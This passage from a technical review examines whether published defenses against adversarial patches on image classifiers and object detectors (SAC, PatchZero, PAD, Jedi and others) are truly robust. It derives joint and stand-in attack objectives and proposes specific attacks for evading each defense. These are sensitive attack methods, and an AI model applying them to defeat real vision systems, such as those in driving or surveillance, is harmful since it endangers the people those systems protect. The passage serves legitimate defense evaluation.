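Chen and Wei compare the BPDA results with the attacks that use one patch for all images. Against that baseline, LGS lost 6 points of accuracy under AdvP but 17 under LaVAN. The baseline looks wrong, though. An undefended classifier has nothing for BPDA to approximate, so its accuracy should be about the same with and without it. Its accuracies under BPDA, 4.38% and 8.75%, are close to the results for one patch per image and far from the 45% and 51% for one patch shared by all images. Against the one-patch-per-image baseline, RLID lost only 1.9 and 1.1 points, or 15 and 9 images out of 800.

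The paper specifies only that BPDA uses "a differentiable approximation" in the backward pass. The results suggest that this approximation treated the whole defense module as the identity function, because Digital Watermarking collapsed and LGS didn't. The same approximation had failed against LGS in 2018 and broken Digital Watermarking in 2020.

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which shares a corresponding author with RLID, reports the same pattern. On ImageNet photos that Inception v3 had classified correctly, LGS kept 55.5% and 50.4% accuracy under the two BPDA attacks, while Digital Watermarking kept 1.2% and 9.4%. Kang and colleagues don't name the substitute for these defenses either, but Fu and colleagues, who follow a similar protocol, use the identity function.

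Of Digital Watermarking and LGS, LGS is the one an attacker can differentiate directly. Kang and colleagues say nearly the reverse when they suggest that Digital Watermarking was broken because its gradients are easy to obtain, while LGS takes adaptive attacks into account. A longer version of their work, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), still lists LGS among the defenses designed to withstand adaptive attacks. Both the RLID and DIFFender papers cite Chiang and colleagues for the certified defense they built in response to these breaks, but not for the breaks themselves.

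Other differences could also have helped LGS on the traffic signs. That experiment had 43 classes instead of 1,000, used a different classifier, and ran attacks for at most 100 steps, compared with up to 1,000 in the original LGS paper. The patch size should have hurt LGS, because the patch covered 5% of the image, more than the roughly 4% that a 60-by-60 patch covers on Inception v3. Rerunning the traffic sign experiment with the true derivative of the smoothing step would be the obvious check, but nobody has published one.

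### What this means for RLID

An attack that leaves LGS at 77% provides little evidence about RLID. The attack may be too weak, and if it used the identity, it ignored RLID's localizer, which would explain why adding BPDA made almost no difference. RLID consists mostly of ordinary neural network layers, so an attacker could probably differentiate through nearly all of it.

A simpler attack in the same paper reduced RLID's accuracy to 83.88%, lower than either BPDA attack did. It pastes ordinary stickers onto the sign and searches for the best position without using gradients or any knowledge of the defense. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sticker attack chooses its position while the BPDA attacks get a random one. Still, an attack with full knowledge of the defense should do at least as well as one that lacks it.

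Chen and Wei also mention that RLID works much less well on patches with smoother edges or shapes unlike those in its training data. An adaptive attacker would start with such patches. RLID's 88% and 89% are therefore not good evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, though none of this shows that RLID is broken.

### How much of the accuracy was real?

For 42-by-42 patches on ImageNet, at least 64 of LGS's 78 points of accuracy (82%) and at least 43 of Digital Watermarking's 56 (77%) depended on the attacker ignoring the defense. For 60-by-60 patches, the shares rise to 96% and 89%. These are minimums because a stronger attack, or one not limited to placing patches in the corners, could only lower the remaining accuracy.

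Obfuscated gradients, in the strict sense, explain only the claims about attackers who knew of the defense. These are Hayes's argument that a masked patch leaves nothing to optimize and the 18% success rate of BPDA against LGS. The headline figures came from attacks that never tried to differentiate the defense, so there was no gradient to hide.

The remaining accuracy isn't necessarily due to the defense either, because an undefended classifier also gets some attacked images right. Chiang and colleagues measured this baseline on small images, allowing patches anywhere and averaging results over three networks. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, accuracy was 0.4% without a defense and 0.5% with LGS. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 2-by-2 patches, LGS lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 60.7%.

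Digital Watermarking did somewhat better against the larger CIFAR-10 patches, with 15.6% accuracy under attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.5% to 45.3%. Against 2-by-2 patches, its accuracy was 20.2%, lower than the 25.4% without any defense. The 15.6% may reflect real protection, or only that the identity function wasn't the best substitute for the defense when constructing the attack.

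## Were learned patch segmenters robust, or were the attacks on them too weak?

The attacks were too weak. SAC and PatchZero, the two best-known defenses with trained localizers, kept most of their accuracy against the substitute-gradient attacks in their own papers. A later attack on the localizer and object detector together reduced mean average precision (mAP) to 7% or less for both defenses.

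SAC (Liu et al., CVPR 2022) and PatchZero (Xu et al., WACV 2023) had made the strongest claims of any removal defenses. Both teams knew how earlier defenses had failed, so they attacked their own pipelines with BPDA and trained their segmenters on patches designed to fool those segmenters.

### SAC under its own attack

Liu and colleagues trained a small segmentation network on 50,000 images with ready-made patches. They then trained it for one more epoch on patches computed against the network itself, a step they call self adversarial training.

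They tested the defense on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from xView, a set of overhead images. The attack ran 200 steps of 0.01 with no limit on pixel values, and they repeated it three times with the patch in different random places. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half (the shared area divided by the total area of the two boxes). On clean images, mAP was 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView, with or without SAC. Under attack, in percent:

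| Dataset and patch size | No defense | SAC, attack ignores it | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75×75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| COCO, 100×100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| COCO, 125×125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| xView, 50×50 | 8.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| xView, 75×75 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| xView, 100×100 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

An attacker with full knowledge of SAC gained between 0.6 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation across the three rounds was 0.3 to 1.2 points, so some of that gain may be noise. Other defenses lost much more. For example, LGS fell from 35.2% to 15.9% on COCO with 100-by-100 patches when the attack treated it as the identity function. The same substitute had done little damage to LGS on traffic signs.

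Liu and colleagues also ran the attack on partial versions of SAC, again on COCO with 100-by-100 patches. With only the first stage of training and no shape completion, mAP was 18.7%, barely above the 14.4% without a defense, so the straight-through gradient can get past a segmenter of this design. Self adversarial training raised mAP to 40.5%, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%. Self adversarial training may have helped by eliminating most of the patches that escape the segmenter, or by making them harder for this particular attack to find.

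SAC's other tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. Liu and colleagues tried two more attack algorithms, a different object detector, and patches of other shapes, and SAC mostly held up. But all the adaptive attacks maximized the detector's loss through the same chain of substitute derivatives. If that objective misdirects the search, a different optimizer probably won't fix it.

They also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches, where it reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches predate SAC, so nobody had designed them to evade it.

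### PatchZero under its own attack

Xu and colleagues used a larger segmentation network and went further in training it. In the second stage, they attacked the whole pipeline at every training step with their sigmoid substitute. The final attacks on ImageNet ran 100 steps with patches covering 2% of the image. Accuracy in percent:

| Attack | Largest change per pixel | No defense | PatchZero, downstream-only attack | PatchZero, BPDA attack |
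|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 1.0 | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 |
| AutoPGD | 0.3 | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 |

AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The 70.02% measures PatchZero's robustness to attacks that can change each pixel by at most 0.3. Under that cap, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 can only move between 0.2 and 0.8, while someone printing a sticker can use any color. An unrestricted attacker can use every patch that a capped attacker can, and many more, so the relevant figure is 55.46%, which is only an upper bound on PatchZero's robustness.

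The same table suggests that the bound is loose. On the undefended classifier, the capped attack left 9.40% accuracy and the unrestricted one left 14.35%, so the unrestricted search missed harmful patches that were well within its limits. The unrestricted attack was also weaker with the defense in place on RESISC-45, a set of satellite and aerial images, where PatchZero kept 81.2% accuracy under unrestricted BPDA and 76.4% under AutoPGD.

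Xu and colleagues also tried a third attack, masked Carlini-Wagner, which produces subtler patches. They say it is harder to defend against than the other two, but report no BPDA result for it on ImageNet.

PatchZero's lead over its competitors also depends on which attack one counts. PatchCleanser, a certified defense that tries out many mask positions, kept 64.30% under projected gradient descent. PatchZero beats that under the downstream-only attack but not under BPDA. (Xu and colleagues did not adapt their attack to PatchCleanser, and say this would be difficult.)

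The object detection experiments used Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and 120-by-120 patches, again with a cap of 0.3. PatchZero's mAP was 75.3% on clean images, 66.1% under the downstream-only attack and 60.0% under BPDA. The undefended detector's mAP under attack was 10.9%. The only AutoPGD runs without the cap were on video, where PatchZero kept 73% and 76% accuracy for the two patch sizes. That test used 202 videos and 20 attack steps.

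### Attacking both networks together

*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024) attacked the localizer and object detector together, using 100-by-100 patches. SAC's mAP on COCO fell from 53.6% to 6.2%, and PatchZero's on Pascal VOC fell from 68.9% to 7.0%.

The final figures are about as low as those for undefended detectors, though the setups differ. Undefended detectors kept 14.4% on COCO in Liu and colleagues' test and 10.9% on Pascal VOC in Xu and colleagues' test.

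The starting figures don't match the original papers. The 53.6% is higher than SAC's own score on clean COCO images (49.0%), so the detector or the images must have been different. The 68.9% lies between PatchZero's clean score and its score under the downstream-only attack. If these figures are for clean images, the falls include the harm from covering part of the scene, which no removal defense can avoid, but if they are for images with weaker patches, the falls measure only what the stronger attack added.

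The difference is small. When Xu and colleagues gave their pipeline the exact location of each patch, mAP on Pascal VOC fell 7.6 points, from 76.4% to 68.8%. Their patches were also 44% larger in area. SAC lost 4 points on COCO to 100-by-100 patches made without taking it into account. So even if the starting figures are clean scores, removing the patch would explain only about 8 of the 62 points that PatchZero lost and about 4 of the 47 that SAC lost.

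### A loss term for each network

An end-to-end attack, like the ones the two teams ran on their own defenses, has a single loss at the end of the pipeline and hopes that its gradient will show how to fool the localizer on the way. A joint attack has a separate loss term for each network. One simple version is

$$\max_p\; L(h(x_{adv}),y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|R|}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\log(1-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the localizer's score for pixel $i$, $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding counts relative to harm.

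The first term measures how badly the downstream model does on the attacked image when no mask is applied. The second term is 0 when the localizer gives every patch pixel a score of 0, and becomes more negative as those scores rise. A patch that does well on both terms isn't masked, so the real pipeline passes the attacked image to the model unchanged, barring false alarms elsewhere in the image.

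This objective contains no mask, so it has no threshold to differentiate through and no sudden jump. The attacker still tests each candidate patch on the real pipeline and keeps the best.

### Why the end-to-end gradient stalls

When the patch is fully masked, the end-to-end gradient is computed on an image with a black square in the patch's place, so it gives little information about what would happen if the patch were visible again.

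In the one-pixel pipeline with a downstream loss of $4\hat{x}^2-\hat{x}$, the STE and the sigmoid both brightened a pixel that started at 0.8. Neither reached the best patches, which have a brightness just below 0.5 and a loss of almost 0.5.

In the joint attack, with $s(p)$ for the localizer's score, the slope at brightness $p$ is

$$(8p-1)-10\,\lambda\,s(p)$$

At $p=0.8$ this is about $5.4-9.5\lambda$. The downstream term wants a brighter pixel and the localizer term wants a darker one. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.57, the localizer term wins and the pixel gets darker. After 200 steps of 0.01:

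| Weight $\lambda$ | Where the pixel ends up | Best loss | Last loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | alternates between 0.34 and 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Switching | alternates between 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.47 | 0 |

With $\lambda=0$ this is the non-adaptive attack. At 0.5 the localizer term is too weak to change the search direction, and at 5 the pixel turns black, which hides it perfectly but makes it harmless. The attack with $\lambda=5$ still records a good patch because it happens to pass one on the way. With thousands of patch pixels, a badly chosen weight may well make the search miss every good patch.

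Switching between the localizer term and the downstream term avoids having to combine them with a fixed weight. The attack follows only the localizer term while the pipeline masks the pixel, and only the downstream term once the pixel is no longer masked. This keeps the pixel close to the masking threshold, where the most harmful patches are.

Choosing a weight is harder with a real object detector. The loss that Liu and colleagues attack adds four parts, two for the positions of boxes and two for their labels, and its size can vary a lot from image to image. A weight that balances the two terms on one image may let one of them dominate on another. An attacker can rescale the two gradients to the same size, try several weights on each image, or switch between the two terms.

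### Confident localizers

With thousands of pixels, an end-to-end attack may also push some scores the wrong way. For each patch pixel, it estimates whether unmasking it would raise the loss. If it estimates that the loss would fall, it raises the localizer's score to keep the pixel masked. Many of these estimates are probably wrong because they come from the black square. Neighboring pixels also share much of the localizer's computation, so a push to keep one pixel masked can undo progress on the pixel beside it. In a joint attack, by contrast, the localizer term always pushes every patch pixel's score down.

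The form of that term matters when the localizer is very confident. The table shows how strongly different attacks push on the localizer's raw output, before its final sigmoid, ignoring the constant factors in front:

| Attack | Score 0.55 | Score 0.95 | Score 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end with the STE | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Raise the localizer's error on the true mask | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
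| Lower its error on a mask that says "no patch" | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The attacks in the first two rows put almost no weight on the pixels that the localizer detects most confidently, which the attacker most needs to change. The attack in the last row, which the formula above uses, gives those pixels the most weight.

Liu and colleagues used the attack in the middle row to create patches for self adversarial training. They already had a version of a localizer term, then, but they didn't combine it with the detector's loss in the attack they used to test SAC.

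### Patches that look natural

Attackers have also evaded SAC without using its gradient. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model to generate patches that resemble ordinary pictures, and SAC failed to protect object detectors from them. The paper suggests that SAC failed because its segmenter learned from patches that look like noise.

*AdvLogo* (2024) also makes its patches with a diffusion model, and compares them with AdvPatch, a more conventional attack. Without a defense, AdvPatch can do more damage to some detectors, but with SAC in place AdvLogo does more, because SAC finds AdvPatch's patches. Keeping the patch natural-looking seems to serve the same purpose as the localizer term, though more crudely, since the attacker only guesses what the localizer will miss.

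PatchZero has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues show a patch with a texture like that of the background, which their localizer missed.

These results make it less likely that the collapse under the joint attack was specific to one attack algorithm. They also don't fit the idea that only an attacker with perfect gradients could break SAC.

### Does training the segmenter help?

Self adversarial training evidently helped SAC's segmenter against the attacks used in training, but it did not teach the segmenter to catch every patch. The joint attack still produced patches that hide from the segmenter and fool the detector at the same time, which is harder than hiding alone.

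SAC trained its segmenter on patches that attacked only the detector and patches that attacked only the segmenter, but not on patches that had to attack both. PatchZero did train its segmenter on attacks against the whole pipeline, and Xu and colleagues present it as a key contribution that the defense ends up robust even though the attacker moves last. But that attacker always used the same end-to-end loss, so the result is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses a different one.

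A defender could train the segmenter on joint attacks too. That might work, but the evaluator would then have to compute new joint attacks against the retrained segmenter. Xu and colleagues found that a PatchZero trained on one attack usually does well against others, scoring at most about 10 points lower than one trained on the attack being tested. But none of those attacks targeted the localizer.

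Another option is to train the object detector itself to withstand patches, so that there is no separate localizer to fool. *PBCAT* (2025) does this, partly because adaptive attacks may get around other kinds of defense, and notes that only a few earlier papers had explored it. Liu and colleagues tested basic adversarial training as a baseline. It scored 18.6% on COCO with 100-by-100 patches and lowered the clean score from 49.0% to 40.2%. SAC scored much higher, at 44.0%, but only 6.2% under the joint attack.

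### The coverage guarantee

SAC's guarantee still holds under the joint attack, but it doesn't help much because it requires the raw mask to be close to the true one. A joint attack directly targets that condition.

Shape completion can respond when the segmenter marks very few pixels, but it then covers too little of the patch. Suppose the segmenter marks only a 2-by-2 block in the middle of a 100-by-100 patch. With the settings in Liu and colleagues' paper, SAC's search over tolerances doesn't accept the 25-by-25 squares containing the block until its last round. Together those squares cover 48 by 48 pixels, less than a quarter of the patch. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the raw mask was far from the true one.

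### SemPrior and hand-written rules

Feng and colleagues (2024) propose their own defense, SemPrior, which builds in knowledge about what ordinary scenes contain (semantic priors). Trained patch detectors struggle to learn this from examples. SemPrior addresses a weakness in SAC, which recognizes only a narrow range of patch appearances and so can miss natural-looking patches. But an attacker who knows the priors can add them to the joint loss, so SemPrior needs the same kind of test as SAC and PatchZero.

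An earlier paper, *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022), gives an example of such a test. It replaces the trained localizer with three fixed rules. The first blacks out large rectangles full of fine detail, using a depth map to spare the edges of real objects. The second blacks out pixels surrounded by many different, strongly saturated colors. The third changes colors that are rare in ordinary images to the nearest common color.

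The test of the rules used 165 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The undefended detector's mAP was 44.67% on clean images and 19.33% under attack. With the rules, mAP was 44.33% under an attack that was not designed to evade them.

Two adaptive attacks were designed to avoid triggering the rules instead of differentiating through them. For one, an outside evaluation team designed a gray patch with a white cross, eight pixels wide, through the middle. Gray has no saturation, so the patch can't trigger the color saturation rule, and the cross probably splits the detailed area into pieces too small to trigger the fine-detail rule. This attack reduced mAP to 38.00%. Most of the remaining damage came from false detections, which rose from 0.79 per clean image to 3.3.

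The second attack allowed colors that weren't too saturated or too rare, and let the cross be any uniform color. That should give the attacker more freedom, yet mAP was 43.33%, so this attack did less damage than the gray one. The search evidently missed more effective patches, and the true worst-case mAP is probably lower than either figure.

Still, the rules did more than hide a gradient. The gray patch got past them but did much less damage than an unrestricted patch, which suggests that following the rules limits the damage a patch can do. How much it limits the damage depends on what a better search would find. Feng, Jha and Prakash say that breaking their defense would take other methods of generating attacks.

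### RADAP

RADAP, the 2023 face recognition defense, has a trained localizer and a step that repairs the mask, much like SAC. The RADAP paper tests it with an attack that passes the gradient through a sigmoid in place of the threshold. PatchZero kept 60.0% on Pascal VOC under this kind of end-to-end attack, so good results against it don't show that RADAP would withstand a joint attack.

RADAP's own results give two reasons to doubt its robustness to adaptive attacks. First, without the repair step, the sigmoid attack reduced accuracy against glasses-shaped patches to 16.5%, so the localizer alone is easy to fool. The repair step relies on the localizer's mask, which a joint attack is designed to shrink as much as possible. Second, the same sigmoid attack did less damage to SAC than an attack designed without regard to SAC, at least with irregular patches. An evaluation that uses such a weak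 attack can easily overestimate a defense. RADAP's robustness is therefore unproven, though these results don't show that anyone has broken it.

### Obfuscated gradients or a poor objective?

The attacks were too weak, mostly because their objective was poor. The SAC and PatchZero teams had already replaced the threshold's zero derivative with one informative enough for attacks to defeat SAC's segmenter before self adversarial training and to reduce PatchZero's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 55.5%.

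The hard mask is still partly responsible, because it deletes the patch and the end-to-end gradient is then computed on the wrong image. Athalye and colleagues also count incorrect gradients as obfuscated, so their term could apply here. But a better substitute for the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The gradient would still start from an image without the patch, so the attacker has to change the loss.

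The end-to-end attacks achieved little compared with the joint attack. On COCO with 100-by-100 patches, SAC's mAP was 45.0% when the attack ignored SAC, 44.0% under the end-to-end attack and 6.2% under the joint attack. The end-to-end attack therefore lowered mAP by 1 point, compared with about 39 for the joint attack. For PatchZero on Pascal VOC, the corresponding mAPs were 66.1%, 60.0% and 7.0%, so the drops were about 6 and 59 points.

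These comparisons mix experiments with different setups, and part of PatchZero's gap may come from the 0.3 cap on pixel changes in Xu and colleagues' test. A cleaner experiment would run both attacks with the same detector, images, patches, cap and number of steps, and change only the loss.

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. The pattern is older than patch segmenters. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose authors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, and concluded that such evaluations are typically incomplete.

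## What does it show when a defense's gradient is hard to obtain?

A hard-to-obtain gradient shows that gradient-based attacks are difficult, but not that harmful patches don't exist. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues still rates some defenses as "relatively robust" because attackers struggle to optimize through them. For others, it gives the better reason that a patch becomes much less effective when it stops looking suspicious. That would be real robustness, but published tests rarely show which explanation is right.

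### The benchmark

Zheng and colleagues trained 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. They applied each patch to 1,000 photos, usually placing a copy on every person to hide them from the detector. They then tested nine defenses that have no mathematical guarantees and two that do. The score is average precision (AP) for the class "person", the single-class version of mAP.

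The main results come from patches made against the detectors alone. The table shows AP in percent for five of the defenses against patches that hide people. "Lowest" is the worst result for any pairing of a detector and an attack.

| Defense | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 76.5 | 55.8 |
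| Jedi | Disordered pixels (high entropy) | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| DIFFender | Areas that a text-guided diffusion model picks out | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations inside the detector | 56.7 | 6.4 |

An attacker who knows the defense can always use a ready-made patch, so each defense's lowest score against such patches is an upper limit on its robustness. The lowest scores of Jedi, DIFFender and Zmask all come from one fragile detector, which averaged only 4.6% with no defense. These three defenses also start about 20 points below PAD and NutNet, so their scores have less room to fall. A small drop under adaptive attack wouldn't make them more robust than a defense that falls from 76% to 60%.

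### Each defense faced a different attack

Zheng and colleagues describe the adaptive attacks in a supplement. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reran the attack from each defense's own paper. They had to rebuild DIFFender first because its published code was incomplete. Adyolo and NAPGuard use a trained network to detect patches, so the attack's loss included that network's output, as in a joint attack. For LGS, the attack rewarded smooth patches. For PAD, they used the least direct attack, trying to make the patch blend in with its surroundings.

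Among the defenses that detect or segment patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected. SAC and LGS were easy to bypass, and NutNet suffered more than DIFFender. The attacks on Zmask and Jedi were ineffective. Zheng and colleagues plot these results but do not give the AP values in the text.

This comparison does not separate the strength of each defense from the quality of the attack on it. The attacks on Adyolo and NAPGuard used the localizer's own output, while the attack on PAD relied on a guess about its localizer. PAD might also have failed against an equally direct attack.

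Rerunning the defenders' own attacks doesn't solve this problem, since those attacks are often too weak. SAC shows how much the setup matters. Liu and colleagues' own adaptive attack barely hurt SAC, yet the benchmark reports replicating that attack and easily bypassing SAC. The benchmark used different detectors and trained each patch to work on many images, but it doesn't examine why the same method worked so much better.

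### Stand-in objectives

The attacks on LGS and PAD used what we can call a stand-in objective. Instead of differentiating the localizer, the attacker picks a trait that probably triggers it and penalizes that trait:

$$\max_p\; L(h(x_{adv}),y)-\lambda\,T(p)$$

Here $T(p)$ measures the trait, such as sharp changes between neighboring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. As in a joint attack, the objective has a usable gradient because it contains no mask, and the attacker tests the resulting patches on the real defense.

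If a patch gets through and does harm, the defense has a real weakness, even if the attack relied on a crude guess. The smoothness penalty was a guess that worked against LGS.

A failed attempt is much harder to interpret. The trait may not be what triggers the localizer. The penalty may be so strict that it excludes harmful patches the localizer would have missed, or so weak that the localizer still catches the patches. The search may also have stopped too early. The failure suggests that harmful patches are rare only if none of these explanations is true. The supplement gives no formula, penalty weight or number of steps for the attack on PAD, so a reader can't rule these explanations out.

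### Is PAD's gradient really out of reach?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result partly to its use of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines the objects in an image. They describe SAM's gradients as "non-traceable" and say PAD's complexity makes gradients difficult to optimize. Athalye and colleagues would call that a symptom of obfuscated gradients.

An attacker may not need SAM's gradient at all. SAM only proposes outlines. PAD computes a separate heat map of suspicious areas, and according to Jing and colleagues it removes an outlined region only if

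$$\frac{\text{area of the region that is hot}}{\text{area of the region}} > t_m$$

where "hot" means above the heat map's threshold and $t_m$ is a fixed cutoff. If the patch stays cool, no outline drawn around it can pass this test. (A larger outline might still pass because of heat elsewhere.) Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), use SAM the same way in their own defense, and say that it can't identify patches and only helps to outline them.

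The heat map is therefore the part to attack. PAD builds it by counting pairs of brightness values in neighboring windows and by recompressing the image as a JPEG. An attacker can replace the counting and JPEG's rounding with smooth substitutes.

Time is a more practical obstacle. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 200 attack steps through the real defense would take 100 minutes for one image, and a patch that has to work on many images would take far longer. A faster approximation of the defense is therefore attractive, but attacking the real defense is still possible, even if it is slow today.

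### Did the stand-in target the right trait?

There is some reason to doubt the stand-in. It was meant to make the patch more consistent with its surroundings, because PAD's premise is that a patch shares little information with them. But PAD's formulas define a window's heat as its average mutual information with its neighbors, and PAD keeps the hottest areas. Taken literally, the formulas flag windows that share a lot of information with their neighbors, which is the opposite of the premise.

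The formulas may still catch patches because of how PAD estimates mutual information. If two neighboring 8-by-8 windows contain unrelated noise, and no brightness value occurs twice in either window, each of the 64 pairs of values occurs exactly once. One value then seems to determine the other, because there are too few pixels to tell coincidence from a real relationship. The estimate is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, the highest possible for 64 pairs. For two flat gray windows, it is 0.

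If PAD's code follows the formulas, this half of PAD responds largely to disorder, much as Jedi does. The right differentiable substitute would favor a patch with few distinct brightness values. Matching the patch to its background would help on a plain wall but could backfire in front of leaves or gravel.

An attacker can also exploit PAD's threshold, which keeps a fixed share of the most suspicious pixels in every image. To escape, a patch only has to be less suspicious than the rest of the scene. The fixed share also makes PAD tend to flag something in images without a patch. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues tested PAD, their own earlier defense, against three kinds of patch and found noticeable false alarms in 88% to 93% of images.

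Other teams have found patches that PAD misses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on five datasets with patches trained on a single detector, YOLOv2. In high-resolution images, PAD often overlooked the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes flagged buildings behind pedestrians instead. The table gives the paper's attack success score in percent.

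| Dataset | Before PAD | After PAD |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| KITTI | 38.4 | 50.7 |
| BDD100K | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| nuImages | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| A2D2 | 43.1 | 48.4 |

PAD made the attack more successful on two of the five datasets. In *DisPatch*'s (2025) real-world tests, up to 40% of attacks still succeeded with PAD in place, depending on lighting and shadow.

The paper on high-resolution images describes no special effort to evade PAD, so a hard-to-obtain gradient can't be what protects PAD there. These results make it unlikely that PAD detects something every harmful patch must have, though they don't show that an attacker could evade PAD on the benchmark's smaller 416 by 416 pixel images.

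### DIFFender and NutNet

Zheng and colleagues say DIFFender held up better than NutNet because its diffusion model is random, which complicates training an adaptive patch. This is a stochastic obfuscated gradient, which attackers usually deal with by averaging gradients over many random draws.

Randomness can still offer some protection if each patch works on only a few of the defense's possible draws, because an attacker who can't predict the draw will often fail. But if one patch works on most draws and the attack was too noisy to find it, the defense only appears robust. The benchmark's result is consistent with both explanations.

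NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary image content, so it reconstructs patches poorly, and NutNet masks the areas with high reconstruction error. This error is easy to differentiate and to add to an attack's loss. NutNet's larger drop may only mean that its attacker had a better gradient, so it isn't good evidence that DIFFender is safer.

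### Does a less suspicious patch do less harm?

Zheng and colleagues' other explanation, for Jedi and Zmask, is that these defenses detect universal properties of patches, and that suppressing such a property makes the patch less effective. If so, an attacker can evade these defenses only with a patch that has little effect.

Jedi's property is entropy, a measure of how varied the brightness values in a small window are:

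$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

$q_k$ is the share of the window's pixels with brightness $k$. A window with a single brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, one with two equally common values has 1 bit, and one with 16 equally common values has 4 bits. Jedi computes this entropy across the image and keeps the areas above a threshold based on the entropy of clean images. An autoencoder then completes the remaining fragments into the shape of a patch.

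*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and recovered up to 94% of successful attacks. The survey also repeats the claim that even natural-looking patches have high entropy.

The entropy formula doesn't imply that a harmful patch has high entropy, however, because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. A patch with only two brightness values has at most 1 bit of entropy, yet a 100-by-100 patch of this kind has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible arrangements. Experiments would be needed to show whether any of them can fool a detector.

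### Evidence for and against the trade-off

*Jujutsu* gives the clearest evidence that such a defense is robust. When its team required a patch to evade detection as well as fool the classifier, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4.9% on average. They concluded that an attacker can't evade detection without badly weakening the patch. But a search that can't balance the two goals would produce the same drop, and the team ran this attack on its own defense. SAC also seemed safe in its own team's tests until a joint attack broke it.

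Evidence conflicts on whether natural-looking patches are weaker than conventional ones. In the benchmark, two kinds of natural-looking patch left undefended detectors with AP of 73% and 71%, while three conventional kinds left 34% to 44%, which suggests that making a patch look natural weakens it considerably. But Wang and colleagues found the reverse on YOLOv3, where three natural-looking patches left mAP of 16% to 23% and three conventional ones left 24% to 41%.

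Their tests also suggest that not all patches have the property Jedi relies on. Jedi located 38% to 48% of the conventional patches but only 5% to 8% of the natural-looking ones. A patch counted as located if the mask overlapped it by more than half, so Jedi may have partly covered others. Jing and colleagues found that Jedi located 0.3% of one kind of patch, although that patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 97.1% to 66.4%, and mAP was 66.7% with Jedi. Jedi barely helped against a conventional patch in their tests either, so its settings may not have suited their images.

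Zhang and colleagues tested clothing patterns restricted to four camouflage colors. Such a pattern has at most 2 bits of entropy before lighting and folds add more shades. It reduced an undefended detector's AP to 0.3%, and Jedi raised that only to 0.7%. In videos of people wearing the real clothes, however, Jedi raised AP from 5.9% to 92.9%. The clothes were not designed to evade Jedi, and a real camera may add enough variation to trigger it. The pattern also covers a whole garment, so these results don't show that a small low-entropy patch would work as well.

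A patch attack that treated all of Jedi as the identity function lowered AP to 64.4% with ordinary patches and 27.4% with larger patches on T-shirts. Without Jedi, AP was 37.0% and 8.9%, respectively. Jedi helps, but it is far from robust to the T-shirt patches, and a better attack could lower AP further.

The trade-off seems more plausible for Zmask, because a patch has to change the detector's internal activations and Zmask detects unusually strong ones. But many moderate changes might do the same damage as a few extreme ones. APE, another defense that Zhang and colleagues tested, clips strong activations. Patches optimized against APE still reduced AP to 48.0%, compared with 37.0% without a defense and 96.2% on clean images. This suggests that extreme activations aren't essential, though the evidence is indirect because APE and Zmask differ in their details.

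### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

For each optimized patch, an evaluator could measure how much of it the real defense masks and how much harm it does with the defense switched off. If the defense masks a patch that is otherwise harmful, the search hasn't learned to evade it. If the patch escapes but does no harm, that supports a trade-off. The attacks below would put each defense under more direct pressure:

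| Defense | Attack to run |
|---|---|
| PAD | Lower the heat map on the patch directly, using smooth versions of counting and rounding, and leave SAM out of the gradient |
| NutNet | Penalize the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the patch, with several penalty weights |
| DIFFender | First let the attacker know the random draw, then hide it and average over more and more draws |
| Jedi | Limit the patch to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness values and plot harm against entropy |
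| Zmask | Cap the activations that Zmask measures while maximizing the detector's loss |

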